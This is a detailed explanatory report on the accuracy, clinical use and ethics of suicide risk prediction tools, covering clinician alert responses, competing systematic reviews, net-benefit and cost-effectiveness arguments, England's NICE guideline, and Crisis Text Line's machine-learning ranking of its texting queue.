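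Clinicians in Washington were puzzled when the model flagged people they did not expect and left out others with several past attempts or admissions. They couldn't see which facts had raised a patient's score, so they couldn't tell whether an unexpected flag reflected a real risk or a mistake. Yarborough and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians were less likely to respond to a model's output when it conflicted with their own assessment. Their reluctance is understandable, but it limits the model's value, because a flag adds information only when it differs from what the clinician already thinks. Explaining the scores might help, but a model that is easier to explain may be less accurate. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, describe a Dutch team whose more complex model was more accurate but harder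 for clinicians to understand.

Some Washington clinicians had never seen a flag because they had to turn on the display manually, and several did not know how or had not done so. This may partly explain why Richards and colleagues found that staff at the same clinic rarely used the C-SSRS when the flag was the only prompt. Response data alone do not distinguish flags that clinicians never saw from those they considered and rejected.

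### Judgement or fatigue

Overriding an alert can be a good decision. The clinician may know that the patient's last crisis is over, that a psychiatrist saw them yesterday, or that a questionnaire is unsuitable for someone with advanced dementia. An override can also be a sign of alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop giving each one much thought. A health system should leave room for good judgement but reduce or redesign alerts that wear people out.

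In Vanderbilt's trial, the software assigned alerts at random, so patients in the two groups should have been equally in need of screening. Clinicians chose to screen 42% of one group and 4% of the other. Most of that difference must come from whether the alert caught their attention, not from their judgement about patients. At least for passive flags, then, when clinicians do not respond, it is mostly because they did not notice the flag or did not stop to consider it.

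The 58% of pop-ups that did not lead to screening are harder to interpret. The suicide alerts alone are very unlikely to have caused fatigue, because the 71 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups in six months, about four each. But clinicians see many other alerts, and their response to this one might have faded over a longer period.

A rate of 58% is also ordinary for clinical alerts. Clinicians overrode 60% of blood pressure alerts for kidney patients in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, and 64% of some 103,000 medication alerts in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. Doctors in the second study may have been using some judgement, since they overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill emergency patients and 69% for the least ill. High compliance would not prove that clinicians were using judgement. VA's clinicians now acknowledge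 nearly every flag, but VA tracks whether they do, and they may acknowledge flags without considering them.

For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings and judged 158 of them, about a third, to be inappropriate. No published study appears to have reviewed overrides of suicide flags in this way, or to have compared how patients fared after clinicians overrode a flag with how they fared after clinicians accepted one.

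A simple count of attempts after accepted and overridden flags could mislead in either direction. Clinicians presumably accept flags for the patients who worry them most, which makes attempts more common after accepted flags, and then help those patients, which makes attempts less common. Attempts are also so rare that nearly every override looks right in hindsight. At an attempt rate of 0.45%, fewer than one attempt would be expected after the 168 pop-ups without a decision to screen, even if clinicians had ignored them at random.

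A quicker test would be to have a nurse screen a random sample of flagged patients after the clinician has responded, whether or not the clinician overrode the flag. If overrides reflect good judgement, patients whose flags were overridden should disclose suicidal thoughts much less often than other flagged patients. If the true rates were 4% and 10%, about 280 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would miss people who conceal their thoughts, but researchers would not have to wait for anyone to come to harm.

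The alert software could provide the rest of the evidence if it logged when each flag appeared, whether the clinician opened it, how long they spent on it, what they chose and how many other alerts they had seen that day. If clinicians are fatigued, they should respond less as alerts accumulate, even for patients with the same risk, whereas responses based on judgement should depend on facts about the patient, such as a recent assessment or a change in symptoms. Similar logs would help evaluate other people who review flags, including OpenAI's human reviewers.

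A current trial may show whether giving clinicians a score helps patients. Mass General Brigham's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System* is due to enrol 4,000 people who come to an emergency department with a psychiatric concern. According to the summary for Massachusetts General Hospital, the researchers will count suicide attempts over the following six months and examine whether the scores change clinicians' decisions. The trial was still enrolling in April 2026.

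## Whether the accuracy is good enough to use

Researchers broadly agree that these tools rank patients much better than chance but miss many of the people who come to harm, and that most of the people they flag do not come to harm. Two reviews published in 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether health systems should use them. Spittal and colleagues found the models too inaccurate for either screening or deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues, in a review led from Oxford, found that blanket criticisms of the models' performance "are not evidence-based".

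### What the pooled studies found

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
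| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The 82% sensitivity comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have self-harmed and compare them with people who have not. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The choice of threshold explains some of these misses. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the 95th percentile, which flags only one person in 20 and so will miss many of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide.

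The PPV of 6% for suicide is probably too high. It assumes a base rate of 0.7%, which the review derived from its 12 cohort estimates for suicide. Two of those came from Danish studies that combined people who died by suicide with a sample of the general population, so about 5% of the people in the data had died by suicide. Another entry looks like an error because it gives one model a likelihood ratio (the number by which a flag multiplies the odds) of 853, while three other suicide models for mental health visits have ratios between 7 and 13. Those three models have PPVs of about 0.3% in the same table.

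The underlying research is also weak. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

### The base rates behind the headline figures

The review's abstract gives PPVs of 0.1%, 17% and 66% for a likelihood ratio of 10, but omits the base rates (0.01%, 2% and 16%). A reader can recover these by converting each PPV to odds, dividing by 10, and converting back to a probability. For example, a PPV of 17% is odds of 0.205 after a flag, so the odds before the flag were 0.0205, a base rate of about 2%. The 66% is for repeat self-harm, not suicide.

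All three figures cover a whole year, but clinicians often need to know the risk over the next few weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients go to hospital for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, about twice what the review found, the four-week PPV would be 30%.

Spittal and colleagues say that PPVs would be high enough to be clinically useful only if the likelihood ratio were at least 50 with a base rate of 6.5%, or at least 20 with a base rate of 16%. Both combinations give a PPV of nearly 80%, so in effect they require that about four in five flagged people go on to have the outcome. They do not derive this standard from the benefits and drawbacks of any particular treatment, and it is about ten times the risk at which doctors consider prescribing statins. It might be reasonable for compulsory admission,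 but it is far too strict for a phone call.

### Care for every patient

Spittal and colleagues consider two uses for the models. One is screening, in which a flag leads to a fuller assessment. They judge that the models fully meet only one of 12 standard principles for a screening programme, which is that researchers adequately understand how common the condition is and whom it affects. The other is reserving expensive treatment for the patients at highest risk. They object that such services "will largely be delivered to the wrong people", while most of those who later come to harm receive nothing.

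Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm should instead have their needs assessed and addressed. Clinicians should look for risk factors that treatment can change, such as substance use or relationship problems, and offer aftercare that has been effective in trials, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contact or a safety plan. None of this requires a risk score. Spittal and colleagues would prefer researchers to study whether AI can help identify each patient's changeable risk factors.

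This plan is convincing for people who have come to hospital after self-harm. Staff already know who they are, and about one in six will return within a year after harming themselves again. But VA could not assess the needs of six million patients every month, and the large health plans could not do so at every visit. Without a flag, patients in those settings usually get ordinary care, and many are never asked about suicide.

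### Five models that performed well

The Oxford review included conventional regression models as well as machine learning. When researchers tested models on new populations, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to that of models for heart and lung disease. Five models ranked patients well and had adequate calibration, meaning their predicted risks roughly matched what happened. Four are the Mental Health Research Network's models from 2018. The fifth, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness.

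Even these five models have problems. The network's models for suicide deaths overestimated risk by a factor of two to four for the 0.5% of cases with the highest predicted risk, the cases a health system would be most likely to flag. OxMIS also overestimated high risks, though few patients had them. The review rated the development of all 167 models at high risk of bias, and rated only two of the 29 tests on new populations at low risk. Both tested OxMIS, and one was in the paper that introduced it.

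The two reviews agree that most of the research is poor. Spittal and colleagues estimate the accuracy of a typical model, while the Oxford review looks for the best ones. A health system installs a particular model, so the best ones matter more to its decision. Still, the network's models had PPVs below 1% for suicide death because suicide is rare, and good calibration doesn't fix that.

Both groups had already taken positions on the question. Seena Fazel, the Oxford review's senior author, helped develop OxMIS. Greg Carter, the last author on the Spittal paper, was first author on a 2016 guideline for Australia and New Zealand that did not recommend using risk categories to allocate treatment after self-harm.

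### The wrong question

In their 2024 paper, Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that critics of suicide prediction share four misconceptions.

A tool can give a probability, as the Framingham score does for heart disease, but the critics assume it must sort people into high and low risk. They judge models by sensitivity and PPV at a single threshold, although the right threshold varies with the action and the patient. For example, a clinician might require a higher predicted risk before admitting someone who has a lot of support at home. Critics also call AUCs too low without considering what is achievable. For comparison, the most promising models for predicting outcomes in hospital patients with COVID-19 had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79. Finally, critics infer from a model's accuracy that it is useless, but its usefulness for a decision has to be measured separately.

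A dispute about OxSATS, another Oxford tool, shows how much the threshold matters. OxSATS uses 11 facts about a person to estimate their risk of suicide in the 12 months after they come to hospital for self-harm. Cockburn and Large (2025) point out in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* that at a threshold of 2% its sensitivity is 43%, so it would miss more than half of the suicides, and its PPV is 2.5%. The tool's developers replied in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools* (Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, 2026) that its sensitivity is 82% at the main threshold they tested.

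Both sensitivity figures can be right. The developers' threshold appears to be 1%, and Cockburn and Large's odds ratio for that level implies that OxSATS would flag about 46% of the people who do not die by suicide. At a 2% threshold, it would flag 19% of them. Neither sensitivity figure is very informative without the corresponding number of false alarms.

### Net benefit

*Suicide prediction models*, by Kessler (who helped VA shorten its model) and colleagues, recommends judging a tool by its net benefit. This is true positives minus false positives × t / (1 − t), where t is the lowest risk at which the action is worth taking. A tool should have a higher net benefit than both acting for nobody and acting for everybody. Suppose 1,000 people leave hospital after treatment for self-harm, and 160 of them will harm themselves again within a year. A model with the pooled sensitivity of 46% and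 specificity of 95% would flag 116 people, of whom 74 will self-harm again and 42 will not. The value of t might be 5% for a follow-up call and 30% for an intensive treatment programme.

| Who receives the action | Net benefit of a call (t = 5%) | Net benefit of the programme (t = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged patients | 72 | 56 |
| Everybody | 116 | −200 |

The hospital should call everybody, as Spittal and colleagues would recommend. But for the intensive programme, using the model is better than either of the simpler policies, contrary to their general conclusion.

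A flag is useful when t lies between the risk of the unflagged patients and the PPV, which in this example is from about 10% to 64%. If the action is worthwhile at a lower risk than that, everyone should receive it, and if it requires a higher risk, nobody should.

Net benefit does not account for a limited number of places. If the programme had room for only 116 people, choosing them at random would reach about 19 of the 160 who will self-harm again, whereas choosing them with the model would reach 74. A fairer comparison would be with clinicians' choices, which are presumably better than random.

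The formula also assumes that people at high risk are the ones whom treatment helps. That may not be true, and *Suicide prediction models* recommends developing rules that match patients to the treatments most likely to work for them. Researchers have rarely calculated net benefit. The Oxford review found calculations for only seven of the 167 models. These came from two studies, and in both, researchers used the results to choose a threshold instead of first deciding what level of risk would justify the action.

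### How accurate a tool must be to be worth its cost

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), simulated what would happen if US primary care used a model to offer one of two programmes. Each flagged patient first had an extra or longer appointment, at a cost of $76. The patient could then receive either follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy. For a specificity of 95%, the requirements were:

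| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in risk of an attempt | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The required PPVs are low because a suicide attempt is so harmful and the programmes are fairly cheap. Doctors act on similar risks in other areas of medicine. For example, US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, once their annual risk of stroke exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.6% and 2%. Ross and colleagues concluded that several existing models were accurate enough to decide who should get follow-up calls, and some perhaps to decide who should get therapy. At 95% specificity, sensitivity was 26% for a model developed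 at VA and 48% for one from the Mental Health Research Network.

The result depends on how much a health system is willing to pay. Ross and colleagues counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. If the limit is $50,000, the sensitivity needed to make follow-up calls cost-effective rises from 17% to 57%, which none of those models reaches. The benefits are also modest. A model with 25% sensitivity would reduce suicides from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year if it led to calls, and to 13.8 if it led to therapy.

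A more serious weakness is that the assumed benefits come mostly from trials with people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues knew of no evidence that the programmes work for outpatients identified by a model. If the calls were half as effective as assumed, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%, and if they did not work, no PPV would be high enough. VA's outreach is a closer test, and it gives reason for caution because its effect on attempts was uncertain and it had no detectable effect on deaths. Ross and colleagues recommend pilot projects and consider large-scale use premature.

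Spittal and colleagues raise a different objection. At these levels of sensitivity, the model would not flag most people who later attempt suicide, so they would miss out on a programme that could have helped them. That is true, but they would probably miss out without the model too. The objection has more force if a health system pays for the programme by cutting care for unflagged patients.

The setting also affects whether a tool saves money. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a modelling study of specialist care in England, in which using OxMIS with a 1% threshold for extra help saved money and slightly improved health.

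### The English guideline and scarce care

According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the 2022 guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises staff not to use risk tools after self-harm to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. The assessment should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

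Some defences of this advice misread the statistics. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks organisations to promote the guideline, states that tools with a PPV below 5% are "wrong over 95% of the time". But a 4% estimate of suicide risk is accurate if about four in every 100 people given it die by suicide, so one person's survival does not make it wrong. The criticism is fairer when a tool only labels someone "high risk" and staff treat the label as a forecast.

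Seyedsalehi and Fazel object in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE drew firm conclusions from very little evidence. The Oxford review reports that NICE's evidence review on this question included only two studies. This is a reasonable criticism of how NICE reached its advice, but the advice could still be right. Spittal and colleagues examined a much larger set of studies and found nothing to justify changing it.

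The Oxford group's other reply is that mental health services cannot give everyone intensive care, so clinicians already decide who gets it, using their own judgement of risk. Fazel and colleagues cite the only study they know of that tested such judgements after self-harm, which found an AUC of 0.54 over 12 months, barely better than guessing. Cockburn and Large think good clinicians may still outperform the tools. They point out that clinicians try to protect the patients who worry them most, and when this works, the original judgement of high risk looks mistaken.

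Cockburn and Large also worry that a service that followed OxSATS scores would favour older men over young women, although mental illness is increasing fastest among adolescent women. They ran OxSATS on two invented patients who differed only in age and sex. It estimated a 3.2% risk for a 65-year-old man and 0.9% for a 25-year-old woman.

Webb and Fazel (2026), in *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, reply that this confuses a prediction with a decision about who should get care. If the man's risk really is higher, the estimate isn't biased, and the service can still give the woman priority, perhaps because preventing her death would save more years of life. They compare the choice to a transplant list, where everyone would benefit and doctors must decide who has the strongest claim. A score at least makes the role of age and sex visible, whereas a clinician may consider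 them without saying so.

Webb and Fazel are right that banning a tool does not end rationing, but that doesn't mean services should ration by suicide risk. The patient at highest risk may not be the one treatment would help most, and a service could instead prioritize patients by distress, loss of functioning or likely benefit.

### Disputed facts and disputed uses

The two sides differ less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that models rank patients moderately well and that even a good model will have a low PPV for suicide. The main open factual questions are whether a tool improves on clinicians' judgement, whether its estimates stay accurate in a new country, and whether acting on its flags prevents harm. OxSATS, for instance, is based on Swedish records for 2008 to 2012, and Cockburn and Large expect it to overestimate risk in Britain, where suicide was less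 common. Fazel and colleagues accept that it needs testing in new settings. Trials could show whether a tool improves clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes, but not how a service should share out its care.

Nobody in this debate defends denying care because of a low score. In the pooled cohort studies, more than half of the suicides occurred among people the models had not flagged. A low score may also reflect treatment that worked, because developers train their models on patients who were receiving care. Webb and Fazel agree that refusing someone an assessment because of a low OxSATS score would misuse the tool. Cockburn and Large fear that overstretched services would do it anyway. Ryland and Fazel, in *Testing acceptability of suicide risk assessment tools using robust methods* (2026), respond that researchers should study how clinicians use the tools instead of guessing. They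 cite an interview study in which 15 clinicians found OxSATS easy to use and helpful in ambiguous cases, but also saw a danger of relying on it too much. Such interviews cannot show what an overstretched service would do with a low score.

Using a flag to add cheap care is much easier to justify. A PPV of about 1% for suicide attempts may be enough if the care works and does little harm, and unflagged patients lose nothing as long as the added care doesn't take staff time away from them. A service doesn't need the flag if it can afford to offer everyone the same care, as it might after hospital treatment for self-harm.

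When a tool is used to order a queue, everyone in it is still supposed to get help. The service can rank people without setting a threshold, so the AUC matters more than the PPV. If a tool has an AUC of 0.80 for the people waiting, someone in danger will have on average about a fifth of the others ahead of them, compared with half if the order were random. Spittal and colleagues' objections to withholding treatment from unflagged people apply to a queue only if people at the back give up or the service closes before reaching them.

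## Crisis Text Line and the ordering of a crisis queue

Crisis Text Line is the largest crisis texting service in the United States. Volunteers with 30 hours of training answer the texts, and paid supervisors watch their conversations live. Since it opened in 2013, the service has used software to move some texters forward in the queue. Its *Data Philosophy*, a page on its website from about 2019, compares this to a hospital emergency room, where staff see the most serious cases first. Almost all the published figures on how well the system works come from the service itself.

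### From a word list to neural networks

The software is meant to find texters at imminent risk. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) defines them as people who have suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and an imminent timeframe, which then meant 24 hours or less.

In the first version, the software searched a texter's opening messages for any of 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. A match marked the texter "code orange" and moved them to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line found that the software flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, because they had used the word, and missed people in danger who used none of the 50 words. Counsellors also had to read the waiting messages to decide who needed help most, which was slow (Wallace, 2016, *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*).

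The second version learned from past conversations. After each one, the counsellor fills in a short report that includes the texter's level of risk. The developers took the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had rated as high-risk and looked for words and phrases that were unusually common in them. They used a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log (share of conversations with the phrase that were high-risk ÷ share of all conversations that were high-risk)

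Suppose 2% of all conversations were high-risk, but 10% of those that opened with a certain phrase were high-risk. The ratio is 5, so the phrase counts as a sign of high risk. A phrase that is more common among texters who are not at high risk has a ratio below 1 and a negative score. Because the model scores phrases as well as single words, it can treat "not suicidal" differently from "suicidal". Wallace describes a ranking algorithm already in use in April 2016, so some form of this model was probably running more than a year before the 2017 post.

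Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, an undated follow-up, describes the third version, which was in use by December 2017. This version combines the outputs of several neural networks that take account of a word's context. The service retrains them as counsellors rate new conversations. Some words were stronger signs of high risk than the word "suicide". At the time of the post, the model still used only the opening messages.

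The developers trained this version on every conversation that counsellors had tagged with "suicide", a much larger group than conversations with texters at imminent risk. *Individuals who text crisis text line* (Pisani, Gould and colleagues, 2022) covers 85,877 people who used the service between October 2017 and October 2018. Counsellors recorded suicidal thoughts for 23% of them, but a plan, means and a timeframe within 24 hours for only 1.4%.

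Crisis Text Line has not used "high-risk" consistently. Its data chief told Caring Magazine that the first three messages were enough to identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts, and that these were the texters who became code orange. *Detecting Crisis* forecast that greater accuracy would let the service answer about 72,000 more high-risk texters a year within five minutes. But 1.4% of the roughly 640,000 conversations in Pisani and colleagues' data is only about 9,000, so the forecast must have used a much broader definition.

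An article in Interconnected indicates that the service was still using AI to rank its queue in about 2025. It gives no accuracy figures.

### What 90.2% accuracy means

The 2017 post reports that the second version distinguished texters at imminent risk from others with 90.2% accuracy in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations. Compared with the word list, it produced 52% fewer false alarms and had a 13% lower miss rate.

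If 1.4% of texters were at imminent risk, software that never flagged anyone would be 98.6% accurate. (The true share is probably a little higher, because Pisani and colleagues' sample left out texters for whom the service had called emergency services.) Accuracy of 90.2% is also compatible with almost any sensitivity. Suppose 630 of 45,000 texters were at imminent risk. A model with 90.2% accuracy makes 4,410 errors, but they could be divided in many ways:

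| Sensitivity | At-risk texters flagged | At-risk texters missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 126 | 504 | 3,906 | 3% |
| 50% | 315 | 315 | 4,095 | 7% |
| 90% | 567 | 63 | 4,347 | 12% |

The two improvements don't show how often the model errs, because the post omits the word list's error rates. If the word list missed 50% of texters at imminent risk, a 13% reduction would mean the model missed 43.5%, but if the word list missed 10%, the model would have missed 8.7%. The post also doesn't report how many people in the test were at imminent risk or how many the model flagged.

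*Detecting Crisis* is more informative because it reports a sensitivity of 86%, the share of people at severe imminent risk whom the neural networks identified in their first conversations. But it doesn't describe a test set or give a false alarm rate, and a model that flagged 86% of texters at random would have the same sensitivity. To judge the model, outsiders would also need its specificity or positive predictive value (PPV), measured on the ordinary mix of texters.

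Wallace reports that conversations the 2016 algorithm marked as severe were six times as likely as others to include thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and nine times as likely to lead the counsellor to contact emergency services. This is good evidence that the ranking worked better than chance. The share of serious cases it missed depends on the share of conversations it flagged, which Wallace does not report. If it flagged 10% of conversations, half of the emergency contacts would have come from unflagged ones, compared with a quarter if it flagged 25%.

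### Tests on other services' messages

Researchers have tested similar models on data from several other services. Most of these models were given much more text than Crisis Text Line's model has when it ranks the queue, which makes their results less impressive than they first appear.

| Service | Text the model used | Share of cases in the test | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
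| SafeUT, US text line | Whole conversation | 15% | 62% | about 60% | 0.90 |
| Text counselling service (Xu and colleagues) | Whole conversation | about 11% | 87% | 65% | not given |
| krisenchat, German youth line | Texter's messages from a whole session | a third, after rebalancing | 72% | 69% | 0.87 |
| Lebanon's national helpline, translated into English | Whole call | 30% | 89% | about 73% | 0.93 |
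| Cerebral, US telehealth company | Single message | 0.5% | 97.5% | 66% | 0.98 |

SafeUT is a crisis texting app that serves Utah, Idaho and Nevada. In 2023, researchers tested two models on its conversations. At the threshold they used, a neural network missed 38% of the conversations that counsellors had rated as more than low risk, and a simpler model based on word counts missed 60%, although its AUC was almost the same (0.88).

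Four reviewers then reread the conversations where the neural network and the counsellor disagreed. They sided with the network on 47% of its apparent misses and about 60% of its apparent false alarms, so some of the counsellors' ratings were probably wrong. This matters for Crisis Text Line too, because it trains its model on similar ratings. But the reviewers did not reread the conversations where the network and the counsellor agreed, so the review could only make the network look better.

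The figures for Xu and colleagues' 2021 model come from *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, which also reports a specificity of 94.2%. Combined with the model's sensitivity and its PPV of 65%, this implies that about 11% of the test cases were crises. If the share were only 1.4%, the rate of imminent risk at Crisis Text Line, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18%.

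Three trained raters applied the C-SSRS to 1,348 krisenchat sessions with people aged 14 to 25. Thomas (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, reports that the model separated non-suicidal sessions from the rest almost perfectly. It was much worse at telling suicidal thoughts from the more serious category, which included a method, intent or an attempt. A crisis line needs to make this distinction when many of the people waiting are suicidal. Identifying non-suicidal sessions was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had excluded sessions with any sign of suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm from that group.

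Only the Cerebral model, which the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock helped develop, works on a message before anyone has replied. The software first filters out messages that contain none of 275 words and phrases, then scores the rest with a logistic regression. Every ten minutes it posts suspected crises to a channel where specialists review them. Those crises include suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and threats to others. The developers set a low threshold for flagging messages because colleagues had judged one missed crisis to be as bad as 20 false alarms.

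In October 2022 the model processed 102,471 messages, with an AUC of 0.98. On an earlier test set its AUC was 0.82 and its specificity only 12%. The developers say many of the non-crisis messages in that set resembled crisis messages because patients had sent them in the week before a crisis. In live use, most messages were about routine matters and easy to rule out. A crisis line's queue is probably more like the earlier test set, since nearly everyone in the queue is distressed.

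Even the live sensitivity of 97.5% may be an overestimate. The developers counted a crisis as missed only if staff later noticed and recorded it. They also report that the word filter discarded four crisis messages, but a table in the same paper lists 28. If 28 is right, the sensitivity was about 93%.

### Age, race and language

In Pisani and colleagues' sample, 76% of Crisis Text Line's texters were under 25. Counsellors rated 2.4% of texters aged 13 or under as at imminent risk, compared with 1.4% of those aged 14 to 24 and 1.0% of those aged 25 to 44. The ratings differed less by race, with 1.7% of Black texters, 1.4% of White texters and 1.3% of Hispanic and Asian texters rated as at imminent risk. Recorded suicides in the health plans' data differed much more by race, so a model trained on Crisis Text Line's ratings should be less likely than one trained on those data to give Black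 texters low scores.

The model could still do worse for people who express distress in words that were rare in its training data, such as slang, a dialect or another language. The service answers texts in English and Spanish, but its accounts of the model don't give accuracy by language, age or race. At Cerebral, sensitivity was the same for patients aged 18 to 21 as for everyone, though only about 40 messages from that age group were crises. Thomas warns that the krisenchat model may be biased towards the way young women express suicidal thoughts, because women and girls sent most of the messages.

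*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lebanon, offers the best direct comparison of languages. The researchers used software to transcribe calls in Levantine Arabic and translate them into English, then trained language models on both versions using operators' recorded answers to the C-SSRS questions. They classed a call as high-risk if the caller reported a method, some intent to act, or a plan. The best English model identified 88.9% of high-risk calls, and the best Arabic model identified 66.7%.

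The test included only 18 high-risk calls, so these percentages represent 16 and 12 calls. The other reported figures imply that the English model also raised six false alarms, compared with three for the Arabic model. The English model's AUC was only slightly higher (0.93 against 0.91). Much of the apparent gap may therefore reflect how readily each model answered "yes", not how well it ranked the calls. The comparison also used a different model for each language.

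Training mattered more. Before training, the Arabic model identified none of the 18 high-risk calls. Both models are much weaker than today's leading ones, so this is little evidence of how current models would perform, but it shows that a service should test a model in each language it uses. Operators ask the C-SSRS questions during the call, so the transcripts probably also contain many of the answers the models had to predict, which a model that ranks a queue does not have.

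### Moving forward and moving back

When Crisis Text Line's counsellors are ready for another conversation, they press a button and the system connects them to the person it ranks as most urgent. They no longer see the queue. When someone is flagged, a supervisor still decides whether to involve the police.

Supervisors can also influence the order. According to Counseling Today's *crisis counseling via text* (2021), they immediately assign the texters in greatest need to a responder and leave less urgent texters for the next one available. In its own accounts, the service doesn't say how often supervisors override the software's ranking.

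The order of the queue matters most when there are too few counsellors, because everyone gets a quick answer when counsellors are free. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, an insider's account, describes triage as a response to spikes in demand, when the service tries to reach those at most physical risk first.

When there is a queue, reordering it does not create any more counselling time. If conversations with flagged and unflagged texters take equally long and nobody gives up, the average wait stays the same, so:

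wait for unflagged texters = (average wait − f × wait for flagged texters) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose the average wait is 20 minutes and the service cuts it to three minutes for flagged texters. If it flags 1.4% of texters, everyone else waits about 20.2 minutes. If it flags 25%, they wait nearly 26 minutes. How much longer other texters wait therefore depends heavily on whether "high-risk" means imminent risk or any suicidal thoughts. Their wait also grows if conversations with flagged texters take longer.

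The only published figure relevant to unflagged texters is reassuring. Wallace reports that overall waits fell by roughly 30% after the algorithm was introduced, because counsellors no longer spent time reading the queue. If the service flagged fewer than 30% of texters, the others must also have waited less on average, even if waits for flagged texters dropped to zero. But this was a one-off gain from removing a slow step, and the figure is a before-and-after comparison from the service's chief data scientist. The average could also fall even if some unflagged texters waited very long during a spike, when new flagged texters keep moving ahead of them.

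If the service cannot answer everyone, low-ranked texters may get no help at all. Suppose 1,000 people text a crisis line that can answer 600, and 100 of them are in danger. If the line answers people at random, it reaches 60 of those 100. Suppose instead that it first answers 200 flagged people, including 86 of those in danger. It can then answer half of the other 800, including about seven of the 14 in danger whom the model missed. In total, it reaches about 93 of the 100.

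That is a large improvement overall. But an unflagged person's chance of getting an answer has dropped from 60% to 50%, and the unflagged group includes people in danger whom the model missed. A service could limit this harm by moving people forward after a maximum wait or by checking their messages again while they wait. Crisis Text Line doesn't mention either measure in its accounts.

### Waiting times and other outcomes

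*Detecting Crisis* says the service was "positioned" to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts* (2020), which covers 2013 to 2019, repeats the figure. *Data Philosophy* gives 93% for five spikes in demand in 2019.

These figures conflict with others attributed to the service. The Cerebral developers write that Crisis Text Line cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three, and the 75th percentile from 35 minutes to 11. If a quarter of them waited 11 minutes or longer, at most 75% can have had an answer within five. The two sets of figures must cover different periods or use different definitions of the wait or the group. Both suggest that flagged texters got help fairly quickly, but neither has a comparison group.

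The 94% also probably covers only texters whom the model flagged. If the model flags 86% of those at severe imminent risk, and 94% of those flagged get an answer within five minutes, about 81% are both flagged and answered within that time. The others may wait much longer when the line is busy. During a spike after the 2016 US election, high-risk texters waited an average of 39 seconds. *Everybody Hurts* puts demand during the spike at four times the normal level, and *Data Philosophy* puts it at eight times. Neither reports how long other texters waited.

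Some other crisis lines have much less need to rank their queues. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the Veterans Crisis Line answered 89% to 99% of contacts each month in the 2025 fiscal year. The average response time was 8.6 seconds for answered calls and 27.1 seconds for answered texts. With waits that short, moving a person in danger to the front of the queue would shorten their wait by only seconds, except during a spike in contacts. The response times also cover everyone who got an answer, so they are more useful than figures for high-risk texters alone.

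Cerebral reports the largest improvement. Crisis specialists typically reviewed flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system was introduced. The developers compared a median with an average, which exaggerates the change, but a difference that large is almost certainly real. Most of the remaining delay occurred because the software ran only once every ten minutes. Staff still read unflagged messages in the usual way. The developers did not measure whether faster reviews reduced hospital admissions or suicide attempts.

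Crisis Text Line does not appear to have published how many people leave its queue before anyone answers, or how many of those people were ranked low. Pisani and colleagues' data cannot show this, because a conversation in their study begins only when the texter reaches a counsellor. The service has a model that predicts when a texter might disengage, so that a supervisor can step in, but the article in Interconnected describes it as a tool for conversations already under way.

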